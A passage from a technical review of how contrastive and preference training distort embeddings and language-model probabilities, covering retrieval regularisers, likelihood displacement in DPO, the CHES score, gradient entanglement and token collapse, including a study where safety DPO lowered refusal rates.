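| Qwen3-Embedding, chemistry | 0.754 | 0.648 | 0.762 |

REZE had the best score in 27 of 36 cases across all encoders, fields and sample sizes. InfoNCE didn't prevent Qwen3-Embedding's collapse on programming, so relying on a contrastive loss alone can be risky. However, Lee and colleagues used a batch size of 8, which gave each text only seven in-batch negatives, and they caution that this may have made training less stable.

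Including the penalty mattered more than its exact weight. Performance was most stable at weights of 0.5 and above, but on most tasks very large weights such as 5 or 10 brought no further gain or lowered the scores. The main comparison doesn't include a penalty with unadjusted targets, so it can't separate the benefit of staying close to the earlier training from the benefit of removing differences between datasets.

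Lee and colleagues also tested two ways of spreading out the embeddings after training. One of them, whitening, lowered E5's score on chemistry with 100 examples from 0.767 to 0.438. Mohr and colleagues also found, in their dictionary experiment, that spreading embeddings evenly does not make up for wrong relations between texts.

#### Limiting what training can change

A penalty on examples protects only texts like those examples. Training a single matrix $W$ on top of frozen encoders, as Afzali and colleagues did in some of their experiments, allows a limit that covers every possible pair. If $W$ multiplies both embeddings, the similarity of $a$ and $b$ becomes $a^\top W^\top W b$. For embeddings of length 1, the change is at most

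$$|a^\top W^\top W b-a^\top b|\le\|W^\top W-I\|$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the norm on the right measures the most the matrix can stretch a vector. A pure rotation has $W^\top W=I$, so this limit, unlike REZE's penalty, leaves rotations free.

After preference training, the entries of $W^\top W$ differed from those of the identity by no more than about 0.03, even without an explicit penalty to keep them close. Many small differences can add up to a larger norm, so this doesn't guarantee that every similarity stayed within 0.03. The bigger limitation is that one matrix can only stretch or shrink directions that the encoder already provides, so it can't make the encoder detect new features.

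#### An anchor for items that are always negatives

Some items need protection because training never pulls them towards anything. *BindCLIP* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains encoders to match drug-like molecules to the protein pockets where they might bind. Its hard negatives are molecules that resemble a known binder but score worse in a physical simulation. These molecules are negatives for every pocket in the batch and positives for none, so the contrastive loss only pushes them away. They end up together in a remote part of the space, where the encoder learns nothing more from them.

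The remedy is a minimum similarity between each known binder and its hard negatives:

$$\mathcal{L}_a=\sum_i\max\big(0,\;\bar s_i-s_i^{\text{hard}}+\delta\big)$$

Here $s_i^{\text{hard}}$ is the binder's similarity to its closest hard negative, $\bar s_i$ is its average similarity to the other binders in the batch, and $\delta$ is a margin. If the average is 0.2 and the margin is 0.1, the penalty starts when $s_i^{\text{hard}}$ falls below 0.3.

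The term uses no frozen copy, so it doesn't hold the model near its earlier training. It also constrains only the closest of a binder's hard negatives, so the rest can still drift. Qiao and colleagues show the collapse in a two-dimensional picture of the embeddings. In their main ablation, anchored hard negatives do slightly better than random ones, but they didn't test hard negatives without the anchor.

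The problem could also arise with preference pairs. A passage that loses every comparison in the data is only pushed away, much like these molecules. A minimum similarity to the preferred passage would keep its embedding on topic without requiring it to win any comparison.

### Preserving each item's neighbours

A neighbourhood term keeps close items close and allows distant ones to rearrange. For each item $i$, it turns the old similarities to all other items into softmax shares $P_{ij}$, does the same with the new similarities to get $Q_{ij}$, and penalises the difference:

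$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}P_{ij}\log Q_{ij},\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{\text{old}}(i,j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{s_{\text{old}}(i,k)/\tau}}$$

Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence of the new shares from the old ones. How local the penalty is depends on the temperature. Suppose an item has three neighbours with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and $\tau=0.1$. Raising the lowest similarity from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the penalty by 0.008. Lowering the second from 0.8 to 0.6 instead increases it by 0.273, about 35 times as much.

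*Improving Neural Network Representations Using Human Similarity Judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on image models. The data came from people who picked the odd one out of three images, a comparison much like a preference pair. A linear transformation of the embeddings fitted to those choices alone changed the local structure and hurt performance on other tasks. A version that also preserved local structure improved accuracy on a variety of tasks with few training examples. A successor, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), used a model fitted to human judgements as a teacher for other image models, which then generalised better.

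These results support separating local from global structure, at least for images. In a search model, the term would also have to include similarities between queries and passages, which would make it almost the same as the KL term for CLIP.

### Freezing the passages and dropping the push

Re-embedding billions of items whenever the model changes is often impractical for large search engines. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at the online retailer Alibaba, so in *Learning from What You Retrieve* they froze the index and trained only the query encoder. Freezing the index preserves the relations between passages exactly. It also means that queries and passages can no longer rotate together, so any change in a query's direction changes its similarities to the passages.

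For each query, their system retrieves the 100 nearest items, and a slower and more accurate model gives each one a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an item is its reward relative to the average for the list, $A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. A standard reinforcement learning method, policy-gradient training, then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}=-\sum_i A_i\log P(d_i\mid q)$$

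where $P(d_i\mid q)$ is the item's softmax share within the list. This raises the shares of items with above-average rewards and lowers the others. Wei and colleagues' alternative, PAO (Positive-Advantage-Only), drops every item with a negative advantage from the sum and adds $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model.

On the company's search logs, the difference was large.

| Method | NDCG@5 | Recall@5 | Recall@50 |
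| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive baseline | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Full policy gradient | 0.564 | 0.655 | 0.850 |
| PAO | 0.790 | 0.862 | 0.962 |

Scoring the results with a separate language model gave the same order for the three methods, but a smaller gain for PAO. The share of fully relevant items in the top five was 28.2% for the full method, 32.9% for the baseline and 34.6% for PAO.

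#### Does PAO really avoid pushing?

Wei and colleagues explain the result geometrically. Pushing a query away from bad items can send it anywhere, including regions with no meaningful content, whereas pulling it towards good items always moves it towards a real item.

PAO's updates aren't pure pulls, however. The gradient of a log-softmax pulls the query towards one item and pushes it away from the average of the list. Write $A_i^+$ for the advantage if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $S$ for the sum of all the $A_i^+$. Before the KL term, PAO moves the query along

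$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i\big(A_i^+-S\,P(d_i\mid q)\big)\,d_i$$

Every item with a below-average reward has a negative coefficient here, so PAO still pushes the query away from it. Take a list of four items with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. At $\tau=1$, the coefficients are:

| Reward | Full policy gradient | PAO, equal shares | PAO, shares of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
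| 0.9 | +1.26 | +0.79 | +0.13 |
| 0.7 | +0.63 | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| 0.3 | −0.63 | −0.47 | −0.13 |
| 0.1 | −1.26 | −0.47 | −0.06 |

The last column suggests a different explanation. PAO's updates shrink as the shares approach the target set by the positive advantages, which here is two thirds for the best item and one third for the second. The full method's updates don't shrink. If $\bar r$ is the average over the list, the advantages add up to zero, the softmax's normalising sum cancels, and the loss reduces to

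$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i A_i\,s(q,d_i)$$

This is linear in the similarities, so the next update is just as strong however well the model already separates good items from bad ones. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ makes this worse, because a list of almost equally good items produces updates as large as a list with clear differences. The repulsion that ruined image quality in Han and colleagues' experiment also had no factor to shrink the updates as the separation grew.

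Another experiment by Wei and colleagues fits this explanation better than their own. On MS MARCO, they trained a query encoder to match the softmax shares implied by the slower model's scores, again with a frozen index. This method also pushes queries away from items whose share is too high, but it has a finite target. It raised NDCG@5 from the baseline's 0.253 to 0.273. PAO reached 0.274, and had a clearer lead on Recall@50 (0.735 against 0.711). So pushing queries away from items in a frozen index doesn't by itself cause a collapse. But they didn't do a full policy-gradient run on MS MARCO, so this result doesn't settle what caused the collapse on the company's data.

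Fading may not fully explain the result either. Wei and colleagues used $\tau=1$. If their embeddings have length 1, which the paper doesn't specify, items with similarities between 0.5 and 0.8 would have nearly equal shares, and PAO's updates would hardly fade. The equal-shares column shows that these updates would also point in much the same direction as the full method's and be about half as large. In that case, the full method's steps may simply have been too big, and a lower learning rate might have helped.

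#### How much the KL term contributes

PAO had a KL term and the full method didn't, which could also explain the difference. Wei and colleagues varied its weight for PAO only:

| KL weight β | Recall@5 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (no KL term) | 0.813 |
| 0.1 | 0.834 |
| 0.3 | 0.862 |
| 0.5 | 0.820 |
| 0.7 | 0.810 |
| 1.0 | 0.803 |

Without the KL term, PAO still beat the baseline's 0.793 by 0.020 and scored far above the full method's 0.655, so removing the negative advantages was enough to prevent the collapse. But most of PAO's improvement over the baseline depended on the KL term, which added another 0.049 at the best weight. A weight of 1 held the model so close to the original that most of the gain disappeared. The experiments did not include the full method with a KL term, which might also have prevented its collapse.

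The direct evidence of geometric damage is weak. Wei and colleagues plotted a few hundred queries from six product categories with t-SNE, a method that reduces embeddings to two or three dimensions and can distort the distances between clusters. The clusters look scattered after full policy-gradient training. They also spread out slightly after PAO, which Wei and colleagues interpret as useful adaptation. Without a measurement of how query–item similarities changed, readers can't tell from the plots whether the spread is harmful or useful.

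### What each method protects

| Method | Holds in place | Leaves free | Test without the protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaying the contrastive loss | Rank of the right item among sampled negatives | Absolute positions, and relations missing from the replayed data | Yes in MAPLE, though not from an already trained encoder; none in Lean Finder |
| KL term on similarities | Softmax shares on chosen inputs and items | Other inputs and items, and directions that affect no listed item | Yes for PAO; none by Afzali and colleagues |
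| REZE's penalty | Approximate positions of the training texts, after adjustment | Small movements that reorder close results | Yes, with large gains in most cases |
| Near-orthogonal matrix | All similarities, within a limit | Rotations of the whole space | None |
| Anchor for hard negatives | Closeness of one hard negative to each positive | The other hard negatives, and the position of the whole group | None in the main ablation |
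| Neighbourhood term | Relations between close items | Distant relations, and queries if the term omits them | Yes, for image models |
| Frozen index | All passage embeddings | All query embeddings | None |
| Dropping negative advantages | Nothing directly | Queries, and items outside the retrieved list | Yes, but the full method had no KL term |

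## Why preferred answers can lose probability in language models

In a search model, an unrelated passage can gain similarity to a query without the preferred passage losing any. In a language model, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so if an answer outside the preference pair gains probability, other answers must lose some, possibly including the preferred one. Razin and colleagues use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the preference loss improves but the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls.

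Here is an example with one-token answers:

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred answer | 0.60 (log −0.51) | 0.30 (log −1.20) |
| Dispreferred answer | 0.30 (log −1.20) | 0.03 (log −3.51) |
| All other answers | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Difference between the two logs | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.616 |

The loss is lower because the preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the dispreferred one, up from twice as likely, even though the model gives the preferred answer half as often as before. Whether this matters depends on which other answers gained the 0.57 of probability that these two lost. Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, such as "yes" instead of "Yes", and *catastrophic* if it goes to much worse ones, such as "No".

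### Training on a single prompt

Both kinds occur even in very simple training. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned three open models on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on one prompt and one pair of one-token answers. The table shows the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

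| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", and "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
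| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", and "No" |

The size of the fall in a preferred answer's probability is a poor indicator of harm. The largest fall, for Llama-3-8B trained to prefer Yes over No, was benign. The catastrophic cases came from pairs with similar meanings, such as No and Never.

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples or long answers. These may make it worse, but they can't be necessary, because displacement also occurred in a model with 8 billion parameters that was learning a one-token answer to a single prompt.

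### Why "Yes" gains when the model learns to prefer "No" over "Never"

The explanation that Razin and colleagues give is close to the one for search models. With $W_z$ for the output row of token $z$, the token's score is $W_z\cdot h$, so a DPO step pushes the hidden state $h$ along $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, just as a Bradley–Terry step pushes a query along $c^+-c^-$. Any other token $z$ gains score in proportion to

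$$W_z\cdot(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l})$$

Suppose the output rows are (1, 0.2) for No, (1, −0.6) for Never and (0, 1) for Yes. No and Never have the same first coordinate, which cancels and leaves a difference of (0, 0.8). The dot products with this difference are 0.16 for No, −0.48 for Never and 0.80 for Yes. If the output rows stay fixed and only $h$ moves, the probabilities change as follows:

| Movement of the hidden state | No | Never | Yes |
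| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 × difference | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 × difference | 0.41 | 0.002 | 0.59 |

A small movement has the intended effect. After a larger one, the model mostly answers Yes, even though No is further ahead of Never than before. Because $\beta$ is small, the loss pushes almost as hard at the end of the movement as at the start. At $\beta=0.1$, the sigmoid factor falls only from 0.50 to 0.42.

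Real training also moves the preferred token's output row towards $h$ and the dispreferred token's row away from $h$, which favours the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove that with a single pair of one-token answers and a fixed hidden state, the preferred token can't lose probability. Displacement in this setting therefore requires the hidden state to change.

### The CHES score

For longer answers, changes to the output rows can also reduce the preferred answer's probability. Each answer has its own sequence of hidden states. Lowering a word's score at a hidden state in the dispreferred answer also lowers it at similar hidden states in the preferred answer. This makes the preferred answer less likely if both answers use that word at those states.

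In the full formula, each pair of hidden states has a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in practice, so they set them all to 1. The result is the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2,\qquad H_w=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,y_{w,<k}}$$

where $H_l$ is the same sum for the dispreferred answer. A higher score predicts a larger fall.

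For example, a preferred answer of two tokens might have hidden states (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which sum to $H_w=(1.8,\,0.6)$, with $\|H_w\|^2=3.6$. Every answer to this prompt starts from the same state, (1, 0), because the model has processed only the prompt at that point.

| Dispreferred answer | Its hidden states after the first | $H_l$ | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
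| Different | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.8) | −2.4 | −0.60 |
| Similar | (1, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Similar and longer | (1, 0.5), (0.8, 0.6) | (2.8, 1.1) | 2.1 | 0.05 |

The last row shows a weakness of the score, which tends to rise with the length of the dispreferred answer. The length-normalised version avoids this by using averages instead of sums. Neither version can rank the Yes and No pairs, because the two one-token answers in each pair share their only hidden state, so the pair always scores 0.

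Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. They trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the CHES ranking. In all three, higher-scoring groups led to larger falls in the preferred answers' log-probability, while the lowest-scoring group led to a rise. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the answers and the similarity of their last hidden states, didn't predict the falls. However, this test didn't normalise the score for length, and the dispreferred answer was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, so some of the score's success may come from length.

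### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

Displacement did the most damage in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests and trained them to refuse more. Each model generated two answers to every request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts. If only one answer was a refusal, it was labelled as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model was used to choose the preferred answer.

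After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no competing goal of helpfulness that could explain these drops.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so these pairs resemble the example of preferring "No" over "Never". What the two answers share as refusals largely cancels out, and the loss pushes the model along the remaining difference. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

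Adding a supervised term that raises the log-probability of the preferred answer prevented the drop, as did keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Filtering increased refusals more than the supervised term did, probably because the term counteracts the push from pairs of similar refusals but leaves that push in the loss. Filtering removes most of these pairs, and in those that remain, one answer more often refuses while the other complies.

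The filter discards a lot of data, though. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. In this experiment the judge had already labelled every answer as a refusal or not, so selecting pairs with exactly one refusal might have worked without hidden states. CHES would be more useful where there are no such labels. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that much of the displacement in that setting is benign.

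### Entangled gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about hidden states. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\,(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\,(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2)$$

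where $C$ is positive. The margin between them never shrinks, but each answer's change depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call *gradient entanglement*. There are three possible outcomes, shown here with $C=1$:

| $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | $g_w\cdot g_l$ | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
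| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

Yuan and colleagues often found a larger gradient for the dispreferred answer, as in the middle row. In the last row, the dispreferred answer becomes more likely, which is also a concern for safety training when that answer is harmful.

The CHES score has the same form as the condition for the preferred answer to lose probability, but it uses summed hidden states instead of gradients. In both accounts, the main cause is therefore that the model can't lower the probability of the dispreferred answer without also changing that of the preferred one.

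To find which words cause the drop, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an older language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer became more likely when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It became less likely when both answers continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients of "Positive" and "Negative" pointed in opposite directions, while those of the shared words were closely aligned.

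The one-word result seems to conflict with the Yes and No experiments, where the preferred token's probability always fell. Yuan and colleagues' theorem for one-token answers assumes frozen hidden states, and Razin and colleagues prove that the probability can't fall under that condition. But Yuan and colleagues' experiment didn't test frozen states alone, and it used a different model and many prompts instead of one. It at least shows that preferred one-word answers don't always lose probability.

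### Squeezing probability into the likeliest answer

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a *squeezing effect* that comes from the softmax. A gradient step that lowers one token's probability raises each other token's score in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. Pushing down an already unlikely token can therefore make nearly every token except the most likely one less probable.

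The table shows one step of size 1 that pushes down the dispreferred token, with and without the matching step that pushes up the preferred one.

| Token | Before | Push down only | Push down and push up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likeliest | 0.90 | 0.956 | 0.784 |
| Preferred | 0.09 | 0.043 | 0.213 |
| Dispreferred | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The downward push alone halves the preferred token's probability. When the upward push is added, the changes to the most likely token's score cancel exactly, and the preferred token gains probability. Razin and colleagues therefore argue that squeezing can't fully explain displacement. In longer answers, however, the two pushes act in different contexts and may not cancel.

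Ren and Sutherland tracked several types of answer while training small Pythia and Qwen models on preference data. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred answers, the dispreferred answers and rephrased versions of both all fell. To find where the probability had gone, they looked at the most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Probability was shifting to tokens that were already likely, which may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after this kind of training.

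They also found that it helps to fine-tune on the dispreferred answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO. This makes the dispreferred answers more likely, so pushing them down during DPO squeezes the other answers less. In comparisons with the usual method, judged by ChatGPT, the resulting model won 47% before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 47% and 60%.

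Razin and colleagues expect the probability to go to tokens aligned with $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, while Ren and Sutherland expect it to go to tokens that were already likely. Both effects can contribute. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine gradient entanglement with squeezing and argue that when the preferred answer falls, most of the probability goes to the model's most likely answer. In their test on "11 × 12" with a small Qwen model, the most likely answer gained probability even though it wasn't in the training pairs. But the preferred answers also gained probability, so the test doesn't cover the case where they fall.

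### Holding up the preferred answer

Most remedies change the balance between the two gradients. The simplest adds a supervised term, $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, to the DPO loss. In the middle row of the gradient table, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ initially weights each answer's gradient by 0.05. The preferred answer's probability rises if $\lambda$ is above 0.0125, but if $\lambda$ is above 0.04, the dispreferred answer's probability rises too, because the two gradients overlap.

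DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the preferred answer is less likely than it was under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]-\lambda\max(0,\,-\Delta(y_w))\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is again the change in log-probability since the reference model. With $\lambda=0.5$, changes of +2 and −8 still give a loss of 0.313, as under plain DPO, but the loss for changes of −5 and −15 rises from 0.313 to 1.70.

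*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead weakens the push on the dispreferred answer by multiplying $\Delta(y_l)$ by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. In the same example, the preferred answer rises if $f$ is below 0.8, and the dispreferred one still falls if $f$ is above 0.56. But a smaller $f$ slows the margin's growth, from 3 per step to 1.8 at $f=0.7$.

This helps only if the gradients overlap. Yang and colleagues found a positive overlap in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs for a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B. They recommend an $f$ close to 1, which gives up little of the margin, but in the example, 0.95 would be too close to 1 to stop the preferred answer's probability from falling.

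On a dataset of Reddit summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that the preferred answers' log-probability fell with DPO but rose, as intended, with DPO-Positive and with several losses that include a supervised term. Raising that probability doesn't necessarily prevent a shift in hidden states that both answers share, and it doesn't necessarily make the model write better answers.

### What newer work has found

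The fall is very uneven within an answer. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and measured how each token's log-probability changed. Most changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in an answer typically lost about 10, which makes it roughly 22,000 times less likely. A few such tokens can account for much of an answer's fall, which helps explain how a model can write better text while its preferred answers become less likely.

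A score summed over the whole answer, like CHES, therefore seems rather coarse. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) instead uses an influence score to identify individual harmful tokens before a training step.

Im and colleagues also propose a remedy, N-DPO, which discourages changes in the pair's combined probability:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

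The bar means each probability is adjusted for length. In the example at the start of this section, the pair's total fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which gives a penalty of about $1.0\lambda$. If the preferred answer gained exactly what the dispreferred one lost, the penalty would be zero.

They tested this against the older remedies on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's. The table gives the length-corrected win rates.

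| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 |

DPO beat both older remedies on all three models, despite the displacement. The score of 4.1 for Llama is so far below the original model's that poor training settings may partly explain it. Still, supporting the preferred answer clearly doesn't guarantee better text. Results on capability benchmarks were more mixed, and the older remedies sometimes did better than DPO.

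Other work argues against filtering. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that difficult pairs are worth keeping if training introduces them in a suitable order, and reports better results on Llama-3-8B than with DPO-Positive or a supervised term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps pairs that are too similar for DPO, but only as comparison signals, without training on them directly. These results suggest that discarding 95% of the data is a poor default for general training. They don't contradict the refusal experiment, which had a narrow aim and in which most pairs contained two answers of the same type.

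Another line of work traces displacement to the training objective. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that limits change only on the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best solutions to that objective cut the probability of every answer in the dataset to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference value. The loss therefore allows this drop, though training won't necessarily lead to it.

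SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, divides $\beta$ for each answer by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its reference probability. If the preferred answer falls to half its reference probability, its $\beta$ doubles. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* targets the most likely answer directly by penalising the reference model's default answer, but only while the model being trained still ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one. Researchers have also applied the squeezing account beyond DPO. *SPS* (2026) describes the effect in reinforcement learning, where pushing down unlikely tokens in badly rewarded answers makes the model's outputs less varied. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds it in models that handle both images and text.

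There is little other evidence for the 2024 refusal result. No one seems to have repeated it, or the CHES ranking, on a model released in 2026, and the newer DPO comparisons described here use 7- or 8-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024. A repeat would need to generate its pairs from the new model. If that model nearly always refuses, nearly all of its pairs will contain two refusals, and pairs like these lowered the refusal rate in the original experiment.

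## A shared shift in hidden states that ranking losses do not penalise

When both answers in a preference pair become less likely, other outputs must become more likely. In the cases so far, the gains went to tokens aligned with the difference between the two answers, or to tokens that were already likely. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger outcome. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, an open model, to rank answers about driving. On unseen prompts, it picked the best of four answers 99.5% of the time, but almost everything it wrote was the token "textt", repeated. The original model had ranked that token far down its vocabulary.

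They trace this to a shift shared by the model's final hidden states across all answers. A loss on score differences barely changes when such a shift grows.

### Defining the offset

Let $h_t$ be the trained model's final hidden state at position $t$ of an answer, and $h_t^{\text{base}}$ the original model's at the same position of the same text. Li and colleagues average the difference over all positions of an answer, then over a sample of dispreferred answers (usually 80). The result is the *common-mode offset*:

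$$\bar b=\operatorname{mean}\big(h_t-h_t^{\text{base}}\big),\qquad r_t=\big(h_t-h_t^{\text{base}}\big)-\bar b$$

The residual $r_t$ is the part of the change that is specific to one position.

Any set of changes has an average, so the average offset shows a shared shift only if separate answers move in much the same direction. Li and colleagues found that they did in all six runs. They computed an offset for each of 900 dispreferred answers, and the median cosine similarity with the overall average was above 0.97 in every run. The offsets of preferred and dispreferred answers were also similar, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.996 between them.

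CKA doesn't detect a shared shift in hidden states, but the shift does change the next-token probabilities because the rows of the output matrix don't move with the hidden states.

### Why the loss barely changes

The main loss in these experiments scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, with no reference model. For a pair of answers it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]\big),\qquad s(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

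and for longer lists it takes the Plackett–Luce form. As in the planet example, only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. Scores of −1.2 and −1.5 give the same loss as −16.2 and −16.5, although in the second case each token is on average about 3 million times less likely. (The unit here is the *nat*, one unit of natural log-probability.)

A shared shift in hidden states has nearly this effect. If every hidden state moves by the same vector $\delta$, the score of each vocabulary token $v$ rises by $W_v\cdot\delta$, and the log-probability of the answer's own token $y_t$ changes by

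$$W_{y_t}\cdot\delta-\log\sum_v p_t(v)\,e^{W_v\cdot\delta}$$

where $p_t$ is the original prediction. Suppose $\delta$ raises one rare token's score by 30 and leaves all others alone, and that this token starts with a probability of $e^{-20}$ at every position. The first term is then zero for both answers, and the second is almost exactly 10. Every token in both answers loses 10 nats and the margin stays the same, but the model now gives the rare token a probability of 0.99995 everywhere.

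In a real model the rare token's starting probability varies between positions, so the two answers don't lose exactly the same amount. Li and colleagues prove that, for small shifts, the loss constrains $\delta$ along only one direction in a hidden space with thousands of dimensions. That direction comes from the difference between the answers' average gradients.

To check larger shifts, they added trained offsets to the original models' hidden states and rescored 200 held-out lists. The last three columns are in nats per token.

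| Run | Length of offset | Change in preferred score | Change in dispreferred score | Average size of change in margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, driving (collapsed) | 93 | −65.1 | −65.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback (collapsed) | 84 | −14.5 | −15.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback (collapsed) | 282 | −26.0 | −27.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback (collapsed) | 109 | −29.2 | −30.1 | 1.9 |
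| Llama-2-7B, SimPO | 114 | −0.23 | −0.26 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, standard DPO | 14 | −0.005 | −0.013 | 0.03 |

The SimPO loss also averages over tokens and has no reference model, but it adds a target margin. Its offset is longer than three of the four offsets that accompanied a collapse, but it hardly affects the scores because it doesn't point strongly towards any output row.

None of this explains why the offset grows. Raising the probability of a token that appears in neither answer lowers the dispreferred score, which alone would reduce the loss, but it lowers the preferred score by nearly as much. Li and colleagues attribute the growth to shared weights, because an update meant for one answer also moves the hidden states of the other. This is the gradient entanglement that Yuan and colleagues described. It accounts for a shared shift but doesn't predict the shift's size or which token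 becomes more likely.

### Fourteen of 17 models collapsed

The driving data has 5,383 prompts, each with four answers ranked by how bad their physical consequences would be. A standard run made three passes through the data, usually training LoRA adapters (small matrices added to frozen weights). Li and colleagues compared each trained model with its original version at every position of the dispreferred answers. In Llama-2-7B, "textt" gained 89% of the probability lost by other tokens.

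They repeated this with 17 open base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A run counted as collapsed if one token took most of the released probability or if most of its samples degenerated. Six models collapsed within three passes, and eight more in runs of nine or 18 passes. Twelve of the 14 settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Llama-2-7B also collapsed when all its weights were trainable, at a step the team had predicted from the learning rate.

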